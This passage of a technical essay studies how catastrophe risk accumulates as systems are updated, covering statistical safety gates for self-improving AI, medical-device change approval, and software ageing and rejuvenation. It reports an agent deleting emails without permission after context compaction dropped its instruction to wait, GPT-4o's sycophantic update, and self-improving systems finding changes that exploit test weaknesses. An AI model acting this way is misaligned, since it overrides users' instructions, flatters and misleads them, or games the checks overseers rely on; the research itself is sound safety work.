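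Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a version for autonomous vehicles in 2022. It ties each stage of deployment to a guaranteed chance of operating without failure over a limited future period, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). This limits the risk while there is little evidence. If a car crashes in a small trial, its maker can withdraw the others and look for the fault. But when the first failure is irreversible, expanding use slowly only delays it, unless engineers find the fault some other way in the meantime.

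Salako and Muhammad's study shows how much can depend on the details of the record. They consider a vehicle's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before road use that the monitor fails in at most about one in nine billion decisions, and must reach 95% confidence that the failure probability is below a required limit. The study compares four assessors, who differ in whether the record shows the type of each failure and in what they know about the lowest possible rate of each type.

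All four assessors need the same number of safe decisions if the monitor never fails, but different numbers once it does. Suppose it fails once after about 900 billion safe decisions. The assessors who don't know the type of failure need roughly ten billion more to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type, and knows that neither type can be rarer than one in a million billion, needs about ten trillion. An assessor who knows the type but has a lower limit only for the two types combined can never regain that confidence, because the best monitors this assessor considered possible might be incapable of that type of failure, and one such failure rules them out.

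A less detailed record therefore led to a more optimistic conclusion, although the assessors who used it were trying to be cautious. A fleet of a million vehicles, each making ten decisions a second, would need about 12 days to make ten trillion decisions. But somebody would have to establish which decisions were correct, and the calculation assumes independent decisions under stable conditions. It also holds only between significant software updates, which is a serious restriction when the software changes every few weeks.

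### Confidence over many changes

Suppose a system is fault-free with probability p, and each change preserves fault-freeness with probability 1 − q, given that all earlier changes did. The probability that every version up to the kth change is fault-free is

p(1 − q)^k.

If p is 90% and q is 1%, this falls to 45% after 69 changes. With a new version every quarter, that takes about 17 years, and after a century the probability is 1.6%. If the kth change has its own probability qₖ of introducing a fault, the probability that every version is fault-free is

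p × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × (1 − q₃) × …

This has the same form as the survival formula, with the risk of losing fault-freeness in place of the hazard. By the summability theorem, the product stays above zero only if the qₖ have a finite sum. Fault-freeness gives a fixed system a constant guarantee forever, but a changing system keeps such a guarantee only if its changes become safer fast enough.

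If the assessor can't say how the doubts about successive changes are related, the guarantee shrinks faster. Each change then subtracts up to q from the original probability. If that probability is 50% and the assessor is 90% confident that each version is no worse than the last, q is 10% and the guarantee falls to zero after five changes.

Safe operation between changes restores confidence in the current version, since a fault that appears quickly would probably have appeared already. It does not make the next change any safer. A change that introduces a fault does not always lead to catastrophe, because only faults that take effect before someone removes them add to the lifetime risk.

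Could a long history of safe changes show that q is falling? Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule to this kind of record. If all n products of a development method have succeeded, and the assessor started with no idea how good the method was, the next product has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. After 20 successes, the next one still has a 4.5% chance of failing. Applied to changes, the rule gives a risk of 1/(k + 2) for the next change after k good ones, and the sum of these risks grows without limit as changes continue.

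The solution for a single system can also be applied to the process of making and checking changes. If the assessor gives a 50% chance that this process never introduces a fatal fault, and otherwise has a uniform prior, 99 good changes raise that chance to 99%. But a version that has not caused a catastrophe is not necessarily a good change, because its fault may not have acted yet. Developers of AI systems also change their tools and methods along with their models, which creates new doubt about the process. The tests discussed next, which decide whether to accept a single change, can lower q, but they can't show from past success alone that the sum over all future changes is finite.

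### Whether a neural network can be fault-free

Training adjusts the billions of numerical parameters in a large neural network, and nobody wrote a specification against which to prove them correct. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance. In their vehicle study, Salako and Muhammad assume that a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, always has an error rate above zero because it learns an unknown rule from limited data and imperfect sensors. They cite a comparison, on six datasets, of 16 leading pedestrian detectors, all of which made persistent errors. On this view, a network has a hazard floor, and the probability that it is free of faults is zero.

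The opposite answer relies on the definition of fault-freeness, which concerns only the failure in question. A network that makes mistakes every day may contain no defect that could ever lead to an irreversible catastrophe. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) therefore includes confidence that a network's failure probability is exactly zero among the beliefs an assessor might use. Zhao and colleagues place more hope in simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that stops a vehicle. Conventional methods could verify such a backup, which might be perfect and would protect against the network's errors.

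The second answer is right about what the term means, but it doesn't give a number. Neither the pedestrian detectors' ordinary errors nor a network's good behaviour so far can establish whether catastrophic faults exist. Certifiers of aircraft software can draw on decades of experience with similar products, but no comparable population of advanced AI models has completed long lives without a catastrophe. AI models also have a much wider range of possible uses, and a claim that one is fault-free has to cover every input it could receive, including inputs from people trying to make it fail.

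The best reason for a high prior may be that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its defects. This can be a strong argument for a particular model with limited abilities and access. It does not carry over to a more capable successor, even if the successor behaved better in every test that both models took.

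## Gates that decide which changes to accept

Developers can't guarantee that every change they try will be safe, but they can use a gate, which tests each change before it takes effect and rejects those that look dangerous. No practical set of tests catches everything, so a gate has a false acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts an unsafe change.

### Risk budgets

If δₙ is the false acceptance rate for the nth change, the probability of ever accepting an unsafe change is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …, whether or not the errors are connected. A developer can therefore set a total risk budget in advance and divide it among the changes. A budget of 10% split evenly over 100 changes allows a false acceptance rate of 0.1% for each.

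For an endless series of changes, the developer can use the earlier schedule for licences, δ/(n(n + 1)). The gate must then become stricter with every change, and a stricter gate also rejects more safe and useful changes.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for systems that learn from noisy data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replace the proof with a statistical test. Their Statistical Gödel Machine works in rounds:

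1. A search program proposes a change to the current system, such as a different learning rate.
2. The machine trains the current and the changed system from the same random seeds and records the difference in score for each pair.
3. A few short runs screen out unpromising changes. The others go on to confirmation, which uses more seeds and longer runs.
4. The gate calculates a lower limit on the true average gain and accepts the change if this limit is above zero.
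5. An accepted change becomes part of the current system, and the next round starts from there.

One way to calculate the lower limit uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n pairs whose differences must lie between −R and R,

lower limit = average gain − 2R × √(ln(1/δₙ)/(2n)).

A change that brings no improvement then has at most a δₙ chance of passing. The gate can also test a change by betting. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it that each new pair will favour the change. If the change is no improvement, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 1/δₙ is at most δₙ. The gate can therefore stop testing and accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 1/δₙ.

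The experiments show why confirmation matters. On ImageNet-100, an image recognition benchmark, one change seemed to raise accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in screening but lowered it by 4.0 points in confirmation, so the gate rejected it. On CartPole, a simple control task that the current system had almost mastered, the eight proposed changes lowered the average score from 493 to 448, and the gate rejected them all.

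The reported successes have held up less well. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that the gate had accepted a 5.5-point gain on another image benchmark, CIFAR-100, after 30 pairs of training runs. But accuracy differences can range from −100 to 100 points, so with 30 pairs and a 10% error rate, Hoeffding's formula subtracts 39 points from the average gain. Certifying a 5.5-point gain this way would take about 1,500 pairs. A 2026 revision of the paper no longer counts the gains on CIFAR, or a large gain on a simulated lunar landing task, as certified.

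The revision adds simulations in which the true effect of every change is known. In one, where the system adjusts a method for calculating integrals, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one harmful change when they relied on screening alone. Wu and colleagues saw no errors when they also required confirmation. Another simulation compares allowing a 5% error rate at each confirmation with setting a 5% error budget for the whole series. Over 40 rounds, 3.95% of runs without the overall budget accepted at least one useless or harmful change, compared with 0.15% of runs with it.

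The budget reduced the number of improvements accepted per run only slightly, from 5.4 to 5.0, when the best changes brought large gains, but from 1.3 to 0.3 when they brought smaller gains. Wu and colleagues calculate that a test limited to 512 observations could detect one of these smaller gains at most 62% of the time at the first confirmation, 15% at the tenth and 4% at the fortieth.

The guarantee requires independent comparisons and a stable way of scoring them. It covers only the score the developer has chosen. A change that raises a coding score but makes the system more dangerous counts as an improvement unless the score includes the danger.

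*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this method to let a coding agent modify itself. The agent can change only a small added component and the software around a fixed language model, and every accepted change uses part of an error budget. The full system solved more of 52 programming tasks than a control version did, four more with one strong model and five more with another. Wu and colleagues note that nobody has proved that the whole arrangement is safe when the agent's changes also alter the data used to judge it.

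### Bounded risk and unlimited improvement

As the allowed error falls, a gate with a fixed amount of evidence accepts fewer good changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can keep the total risk bounded while the system goes on improving forever. If aₙ is the probability that the gate accepts change n when that change is safe, the two requirements are

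δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite.

A gate that rejects everything meets the first requirement but not the second. A gate that accepts everything does the reverse.

The proof starts with a single change. Suppose the gate sees a test result x, which has probability P⁺(x) for a safe change and P⁻(x) for an unsafe one. Their ratio, L(x) = P⁺(x)/P⁻(x), measures how strongly the result points to safety. The gate accepts the results in some set A. Then δ is the total of P⁻(x) over A, and a is the total of L(x)P⁻(x) over A. If δ is tiny, a can be large only if L is enormous for the accepted results. Hölder's inequality limits this. For any α above 1,

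a ≤ C × δ^β, where β = 1 − 1/α

and C is the average of L^α over unsafe changes, raised to the power 1/α. This is useful when safe and unsafe changes produce overlapping results and C is finite. With α = 2, for instance, the acceptance rate for safe changes can't exceed a constant times the square root of the false acceptance rate.

Now suppose that the risk budget follows a power law, δₙ = c/n^p, with p above 1 so that the sum is finite. Then

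aₙ ≤ C × c^β/n^(pβ).

These acceptance rates have a finite sum if pβ is also above 1. Since β approaches 1 as α grows, some α makes the sum finite for any such p, provided C stays finite. If p is 2, for example, an α of 3 makes β equal to 2/3 and pβ equal to 4/3. The expected number of improvements accepted over unlimited time is then finite, so the system eventually stops improving.

The theorem doesn't cover budgets that fall more slowly than any of these power laws. One example from Scrivens is 1/(n ln² n), whose sum is barely finite. If test scores follow bell curves, the best gate accepts safe changes more often than unsafe ones by a factor of roughly exp(√(2 ln n)). This factor eventually outgrows ln² n, so the acceptance rates for safe changes have an infinite sum and both requirements hold. The system improves forever, although improvements become rarer.

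A finite series of changes has a limit under any schedule. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart (a separation of 1). With a total budget B for N changes, the best policy is to allow each change B/N, which gives

maximum expected improvements = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + 1).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With a budget of 1, Scrivens's formula gives these limits:

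| Proposed changes | Allowed false acceptance rate | Safe changes accepted | Expected improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

A budget of 1 is very permissive, because if every proposal were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With a budget of 0.1, the limit is about two improvements in 100 changes and 13 in a million changes. The last column also assumes that every proposal is safe, so if only half are, its numbers halve.

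### Accepting only changes within a safe radius

Scrivens avoids this limit with a gate that proves changes safe. It has the same attraction as Yudkowsky's case for proof, because each new change adds no risk if the original assumptions hold. Suppose a robot's controller is safe with a margin m, the closest that the robot comes to an obstacle in any tested situation. Suppose also that moving the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Any change smaller than

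r = m/L

then leaves the robot clear of every obstacle. The gate measures the size of each change and accepts it if it is below r. Its false acceptance rate is zero.

In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens compares this gate with 18 classifiers that learned to separate safe from unsafe changes. Each judged changes to a 240-parameter controller that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. None of the classifiers met both requirements. One neural network classified all its training examples correctly but accepted dozens of unsafe changes in the test. The radius gate accepted all 500 proposals without an error.

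This comparison favours the radius gate, because the changes it was given were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. All of them were within the safe radius, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. The radius gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes of the size given to the classifiers.

A single radius also limits how far a system can move. Scrivens therefore rechecks the system when it nears the edge and calculates a new radius around its new position. After ten such stages, the robot performed about 10% better, but its safety margin had fallen from 0.36 to 0.05. A simulated robot arm did better without obstacles, and its margin roughly doubled. With obstacles, its margin almost vanished, and the gate accepted six unsafe changes in one of five repetitions. Each recheck can introduce an error, so chaining safe radii brings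 step hazard back unless the rechecks are perfect.

Scrivens calculated L mathematically for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but he had to estimate it from samples for language models. The zero false acceptance rate for language models therefore depends on that estimate.

The first language model test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. Scrivens called a version safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes within the radius met this standard, but so did 92 of 100 changes outside it. The formula, which divides the margin by the estimated L, gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53.

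The second test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, during 200 steps of fine-tuning. The radius gate accepted 158 steps. At each of the other 42, Scrivens checked the model with ten prompts designed to make it misbehave, and the model passed every time. He then repeated the experiment with 50 prompts covering five types of attack. The gate accepted 151 steps, but the model failed 20 of the 49 checks and was classed as unsafe at the end of the run.

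Scrivens takes this as evidence that the method works with any safety check, but it also shows that the guarantee means little when the check is weak. A radius proof covers only the stated property in the stated situations, which for the robot were 100 pairs of starting points and targets. No one has a formal definition of catastrophic behaviour that such a proof could use for a language model.

### How many proposals are unsafe

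A false acceptance can happen only if the proposed change is unsafe. If uₙ is the share of unsafe proposals at step n, the probability of accepting an unsafe change there is

uₙ × δₙ.

The chance that a change is unsafe and the gate accepts it is an upper limit on the step hazard, because developers may still find and reverse the change in time. If 1% of proposals are unsafe and the gate accepts 1% of those, the risk is one in 10,000 per change, or about 4% over a century of quarterly updates. If the unsafe share also falls by 1% of its current value with each change, the total risk over endless changes is at most 1%, even if the gate never improves. Safer proposals can therefore partly substitute for an ever stricter gate.

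The share can also rise because a system that searches for changes that pass the tests will find some that exploit the tests' weaknesses. Repeated attempts also add risk. If a gate accepts 1% of unsafe variants and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 unsafe variants. Wu and colleagues count every confirmation against the budget, including those that end in rejection.

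### More tests for each change

Scrivens's theorem assumes a limit on how well the evidence can separate safe from unsafe changes. Developers can raise that limit by running more tests. Suppose they run k independent tests on each change. On each test, safe changes score 1 on average and unsafe ones score 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The gate accepts a change if its scores total at least k.

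Safe changes average exactly k, so half of them pass. Unsafe changes average 0, and the standard deviation of their total is √k. To pass, an unsafe change has to score √k standard deviations above its average, so

δ = Φ(−√k) ≤ exp(−k/2).

Solving for k shows that 2 ln(1/δ) tests are always enough, so the number of tests grows only as the logarithm of 1/δ. For a false acceptance rate of one in a million, the exact formula gives 23 tests. A gate with one test and the same false acceptance rate would accept only 0.0087% of safe changes.

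The table applies this to a total budget of 1% over endless changes, with an allowance of 1%/(n(n + 1)) for change n.

| Change | Allowed false acceptance rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5% | 7 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 100 million | 32 |
| 1,000,000th | 1 in 100 trillion | 59 |

The gate keeps accepting half of all safe changes indefinitely, and the chance that it ever accepts an unsafe one is at most 1%. It meets both of Scrivens's requirements without proving anything about the changes. In response to a similar idea, Scrivens argues that several classifiers voting together are still one classifier and face the same limit. That is true if they all use the same evidence, but independent tests add new evidence. His own experiments include three types of g
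ate that ran the full safety simulation on every proposed change, and two of them made no false acceptances.

This result fails if the tests share a blind spot. Suppose 1% of unsafe changes contain a defect that none of the tests can detect. These changes score like safe ones, so half of them pass, and the false acceptance rate can't fall below 0.5% even if the developer runs 23,000 tests instead of 23. If 1% of proposed changes are unsafe, each proposal has a one in 20,000 chance of introducing such a defect. The risk grows to about 2% over a century of quarterly updates and approaches certainty if the updates never end. The ten-prompt check on Qwen had this kind of blind spot, and repeating the same ten prompts would not have removed it.

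Developers also can't easily confirm that a gate is as good as the formula predicts. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that it accepts fewer than one in a million unsafe changes, they would have to test it on about three million changes known to be unsafe and see it reject them all. The record of earlier versions helps only within the limits described in the previous section. A claimed rate of one in a million therefore depends mainly on the argument that the tests are independent.

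Small improvements require even more testing. In Hoeffding's formula, the number of comparisons grows with the square of 1/gain, so confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code. Their gate requires a large enough gain on tasks the agent used to fail and little change on those it used to complete. They prove that the guaranteed gains add up over a finite series of changes, except with a probability no greater than the sum of the error probabilities allowed at each step. But as performance nears its maximum, the remaining gains become too small for this gate to confirm. A second rule, which measures each change's actual losses, allows further improvement, though the amount of testing needed may still keep rising.

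### Acceptable updates that add up to a worse device

Even a gate that makes no mistakes can let a system deteriorate. Some drug trials require only that a new drug be not much worse than the current one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much less effective than the original. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates the same process for diagnostic software. It measures sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. It counts an update as acceptable if neither measure falls by more than five percentage points and at least one rises.

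The simulated manufacturer lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 with each update, switching the two measures each time. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 updates would lower each by 12.5. When the gate compared each update only with the latest version, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

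Comparing updates only with the original version avoids this slow decline but allows large swings. In a simulation where the proposed updates alternately got better and worse, this policy accepted so many bad ones that it did little better than accepting everything. Feng and colleagues instead compared each update with every version approved so far and limited the expected number of bad approvals. This controlled bio-creep without rejecting many more good updates.

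Feng and colleagues' limit on bad approvals doesn't bound the lifetime total. It allows an average of 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time points, and the gate regains its budget as old tests leave the window. With monthly updates, that permits up to 16 bad approvals per century on average. They chose a finite window because a gate with an infinite one would use up its budget and then approve almost nothing. A finite window is reasonable for errors that doctors can detect and correct, but it would not bound the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe.

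The method also assumes that the patients and data stay roughly the same. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for gates that still control errors when the patients or data change.

AI agents that modify themselves have a similar problem, because accepted updates can interact. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that treating each update as a single unit hides which of its lasting effects matter for safety. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) lists testing the combined behaviour as an open problem and recommends limiting spending and physical actions in ways that don't depend on the agent's own updates.

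### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. Manufacturers can now include a predetermined change control plan in their application. The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in medical devices in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

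A predetermined change control plan lists the intended changes to a device, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Some other changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

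Such a plan restricts which changes a manufacturer can propose and how it tests them, which should reduce the share of unsafe changes that reach the gate. This is practical for software that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans, because the device has one purpose and doctors can check its results. It is much harder for a general-purpose AI model, whose developers can't list in advance everything that retraining might change.

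## Repair, replacement and rejuvenation

Some unsafe changes will pass any gate, and a system can also deteriorate while it runs. Its operators can repair it, restart it or restore an earlier version. A catastrophe can't be repaired, so this section considers only repairs that follow smaller failures or are done on a schedule. The effect of these repairs on the total risk depends on whether the system's hazard rises or falls with age.

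### Grades of repair

A minimal repair gets a system working again but leaves its hazard the same as it was just before the failure. Engineers call this "as bad as old". In practice, it usually means mending or replacing one minor part (Lindqvist, 2006, *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*). A perfect repair, or renewal, makes the system "as good as new". Most real repairs fall somewhere between the two and are called imperfect.

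Brown and Proschan (1983), in *Imperfect repair*, use a model in which each repair is perfect with probability p and minimal otherwise. Masaaki Kijima later introduced virtual age, which describes a system's condition by comparing it with a new one. A system with a virtual age of 20 behaves exactly like a new system that has reached the age of 20 without failing. If its virtual age was v after the last repair and it has since run for a time X, Kijima's two models give the virtual age after the next repair as

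model I: v + D × X

model II: D × (v + X).

D is a number between 0 (a perfect repair) and 1 (a minimal one). A repair in model I can undo only the ageing since the last repair, while one in model II also undoes some of the older ageing.

The table compares these repairs for a system with a Weibull hazard of shape 2 and scale 100, so its cumulative hazard without repair is H(t) = (t/100)². Engineers service it every ten periods.

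| Type of service | Risk over 100 periods | Risk over 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| None, or minimal | 63% | practically 100% |
| Kijima's model I, D = 0.5 | 42% | practically 100% |
| Kijima's model II, D = 0.5 | 23% | 95% |
| Brown and Proschan's model, p = 0.5 | 22% | 94% |
| Perfect | 9.5% | 63% |

In model I, each service leaves the virtual age five periods higher than the previous one did, so the hazard rises forever. In model II, the virtual age after a service levels off at ten periods, so the hazard levels off too.

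A repair can also do damage. *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010) notes that in Kijima's approach, a repair factor above 1 means the system is "worse than old" after the repair. The approach cannot describe a repair that leaves a system better than new.

### Renewal on a schedule

Suppose operators renew a system every τ periods, and the renewal itself takes no time and carries no risk. Each cycle then starts with a system as good as new, so the chance of surviving a cycle, given survival so far, is always S(τ). After n cycles,

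chance of survival = S(τ)^n, and cumulative hazard = n × H(τ).

Renewal at age τ stops the hazard from rising above its level at that age. But the average hazard per period is H(τ)/τ in every cycle, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, unless S(τ) is exactly 1. In the example with perfect service, the average hazard is 0.1% per period, which gives the system a half-life of 693 periods, the same as the system with a constant 0.1% hazard in the first section.

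For a Weibull hazard with shape k and scale s, dividing a time T into n cycles gives

H = n × (T/(n × s))^k = n^(1 − k) × (T/s)^k.

Renewal thus multiplies the cumulative hazard H by n^(1 − k). With ten cycles and a shape k of 2, it divides H by ten and cuts the risk over 100 periods from 63% to 9.5%. If the shape is 1, the hazard is constant and renewal changes nothing. If the shape is 0.5, the hazard falls with age, and the same schedule multiplies H by 3.2 and raises the risk from 63% to 96%.

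Renewing a system more and more often can in theory keep its total hazard finite. With a shape of 2 and a scale s of 100, if the nth cycle lasts 10/n^0.6 periods, the cycles cover an endless future with a lifetime risk of 5.4%. However, this schedule needs more than 10,000 renewals in the first 1,000 periods, and it assumes that renewals carry no risk. If each renewal adds r to the cumulative hazard H, no schedule can bring the average hazard per period below 2√r/s. For r = 0.0001, the best schedule renews the system once per period and leaves an average hazard of 0.02%.

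Making each cycle safer than the last can also keep the total finite. If perfect service every ten periods also cut H by 10% from one cycle to the next, the lifetime risk would be 9.5%, the same as the risk over ten cycles with no reduction in H. Engineers would have to remove faults to achieve this, because a renewal only restores the system to its original condition.

### Systems that get safer with age

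A system's hazard may fall because engineers have been fixing its faults. Returning to the first version would then bring those faults back. The hazard also falls during the early period of the bathtub curve, so *Modeling Repairs of Systems with a Bathtub-Shaped Failure Rate Function* (2012) defines a perfect repair as one that returns a system to the end of that period instead of making it new. Operators can get a similar effect by running a new system on unimportant work first.

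Sometimes a failure rate only appears to fall. Lindqvist describes a classic study by Frank Proschan of 17 air conditioning systems on Boeing 720 aircraft. In the combined data, the failure rate fell with time since the last failure. But Proschan found no significant trend for any single aircraft, and concluded that each had a roughly constant failure rate, which differed between aircraft. Lindqvist's own analysis of the data even found a slight increase over time. Differences between units can make the combined rate fall, and differences between tasks can do the same in METR's data on AI agents.

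If each unit's failure rate is constant, restoring a unit to its original condition doesn't change that rate. But replacing a unit that has a long safe record with a random new one raises the expected failure rate, as in the earlier example of the possible defect.

### Software ageing

A running program can deteriorate even though its code doesn't wear out. It may fail to release memory or files it no longer needs, corrupt its data or build up rounding errors. Engineers call this software ageing. The bugs behind it are hard to find in testing because they take a long time to show and depend on the surrounding software, according to Carnevali, Paolieri and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Software Rejuvenation Combining Time-Based and Inspection-Based Policies*.

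The usual remedy, proposed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995), is to stop a program gracefully and restart it at once from a clean internal state. A server can do this when it is least busy, and a long calculation can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. AT&T used the method in systems including one that collected billing data. A companion paper, *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* (Garg, Telek and colleagues, 1995), says more cautiously that such renewal "prevents (or at least postpones)" a crash.

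Rejuvenation works when failure takes more than one step. Carnevali and colleagues model a network controller that runs for an average of four hours before entering an error state and another 14 before failing. If both times follow exponential distributions, the controller has a 75% chance of failing within a day. Restarting it every two hours reduces this to 30%, because a restarted controller has to enter the error state before it can fail. Each restart takes one to four minutes, and preventing failures is easily worth that downtime if a failure would be catastrophic.

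Under a fixed schedule, many systems restart while they are still healthy, and some ageing ones restart too late. Carnevali and colleagues found that adding diagnostic tests, which can trigger an early restart, made their simulated controller more reliable but slightly less available.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

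The computer counted the time since its last restart in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this whole number into a number with decimals. Its registers held only 24 bits, so the result was slightly too small. The error grew the longer the computer ran, so the radar searched further and further from the right place.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in search area (metres) |
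|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target was outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Rebooting every eight hours would have limited the shift to 55 metres and taken less than five minutes a day. This case is close to an exception to the rule that regular renewal leaves a constant average hazard. The clock error did little harm in its first few hours, so frequent reboots would have kept S(τ) for this fault alone close to 1.

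But the soldiers didn't know how often to reboot. On 11 February, the army received Israeli data showing a shift of 20% after eight hours. The error grows in proportion to time, so the army could have calculated that the shift would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours. According to GAO, army officials didn't make this calculation because they assumed other units did not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software was ready on 16 February but didn't reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack.

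The Patriot's designers expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection. Frequent moves would probably have restarted the clock often enough to hide the fault. In Saudi Arabia, the army kept batteries in fixed positions, so they no longer got this accidental renewal.

### Ageing in AI systems

An AI model's parameters stay the same while it runs, unless somebody retrains it, but the software that serves it can age. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran one small language model under six software configurations for 36 hours each. Memory use rose slowly in all six. In the three main configurations, the leak ranged from 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. Because the model was the same in each, Cotroneo and Cukic attribute the leak to the serving software.

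Users would have noticed almost nothing. At the fastest rate, the software would take almost nine months to leak a gigabyte, and an ordinary restart would clear it. Each configuration was run only once, so slower or rarer kinds of ageing could have been missed. Programs written by AI models can age too. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) reports rising memory use in all four applications tested under long workloads.

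Ageing matters more for agents that keep a memory of their work. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions. One system repeatedly summarised its history using GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and by the end 88% of the test facts were missing from its memory. Another stored every passage and lost none of the facts, but it gave an outdated answer for 57% of those that had changed, and it increasingly retrieved similar entries instead of the right one. The agents usually still produced fluent, complete answers, so a user might not notice the decline.

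Replacing the model did not reliably help. In one memory system that rewrites its own notes, switching models partway through a run increased the share of stored facts lost by 64 percentage points, compared with an identical run without the switch. Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger model can lose more facts than a weaker one when it takes over such a memory. Systems that store the original passages lost almost nothing when the model was switched.

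### Clearing an agent's memory

Clearing the memory removes old errors, but it can also remove instructions that keep the agent safe. Agents already do this in part through compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary when it nears the limit of what the model can process. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user told it only to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions. The summary had left out the instruction to wait in 28 of those 30.

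This resembles the Weibull example with a shape of 0.5, in which each renewal discards something that made the system safer. Never clearing the conversation wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since the agents tested by Shen and colleagues sometimes broke an old instruction that was still in the conversation. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. In separate tests, Wang and colleagues had a program extract such instructions and add them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries.

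Operators should renew an agent selectively. They can clear temporary files, old drafts and leaked memory at every restart, but they should keep checked versions of safety instructions, records of past mistakes and software fixes.

### Reverting to an earlier model

Developers can also undo an update by restoring the previous model. *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation* (Garg, Huang and colleagues) distinguishes this kind of rollback, which corrects a failure after it happens, from rejuvenation, which aims to prevent one.

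A well-documented case is the update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update and finished the next day.
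- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

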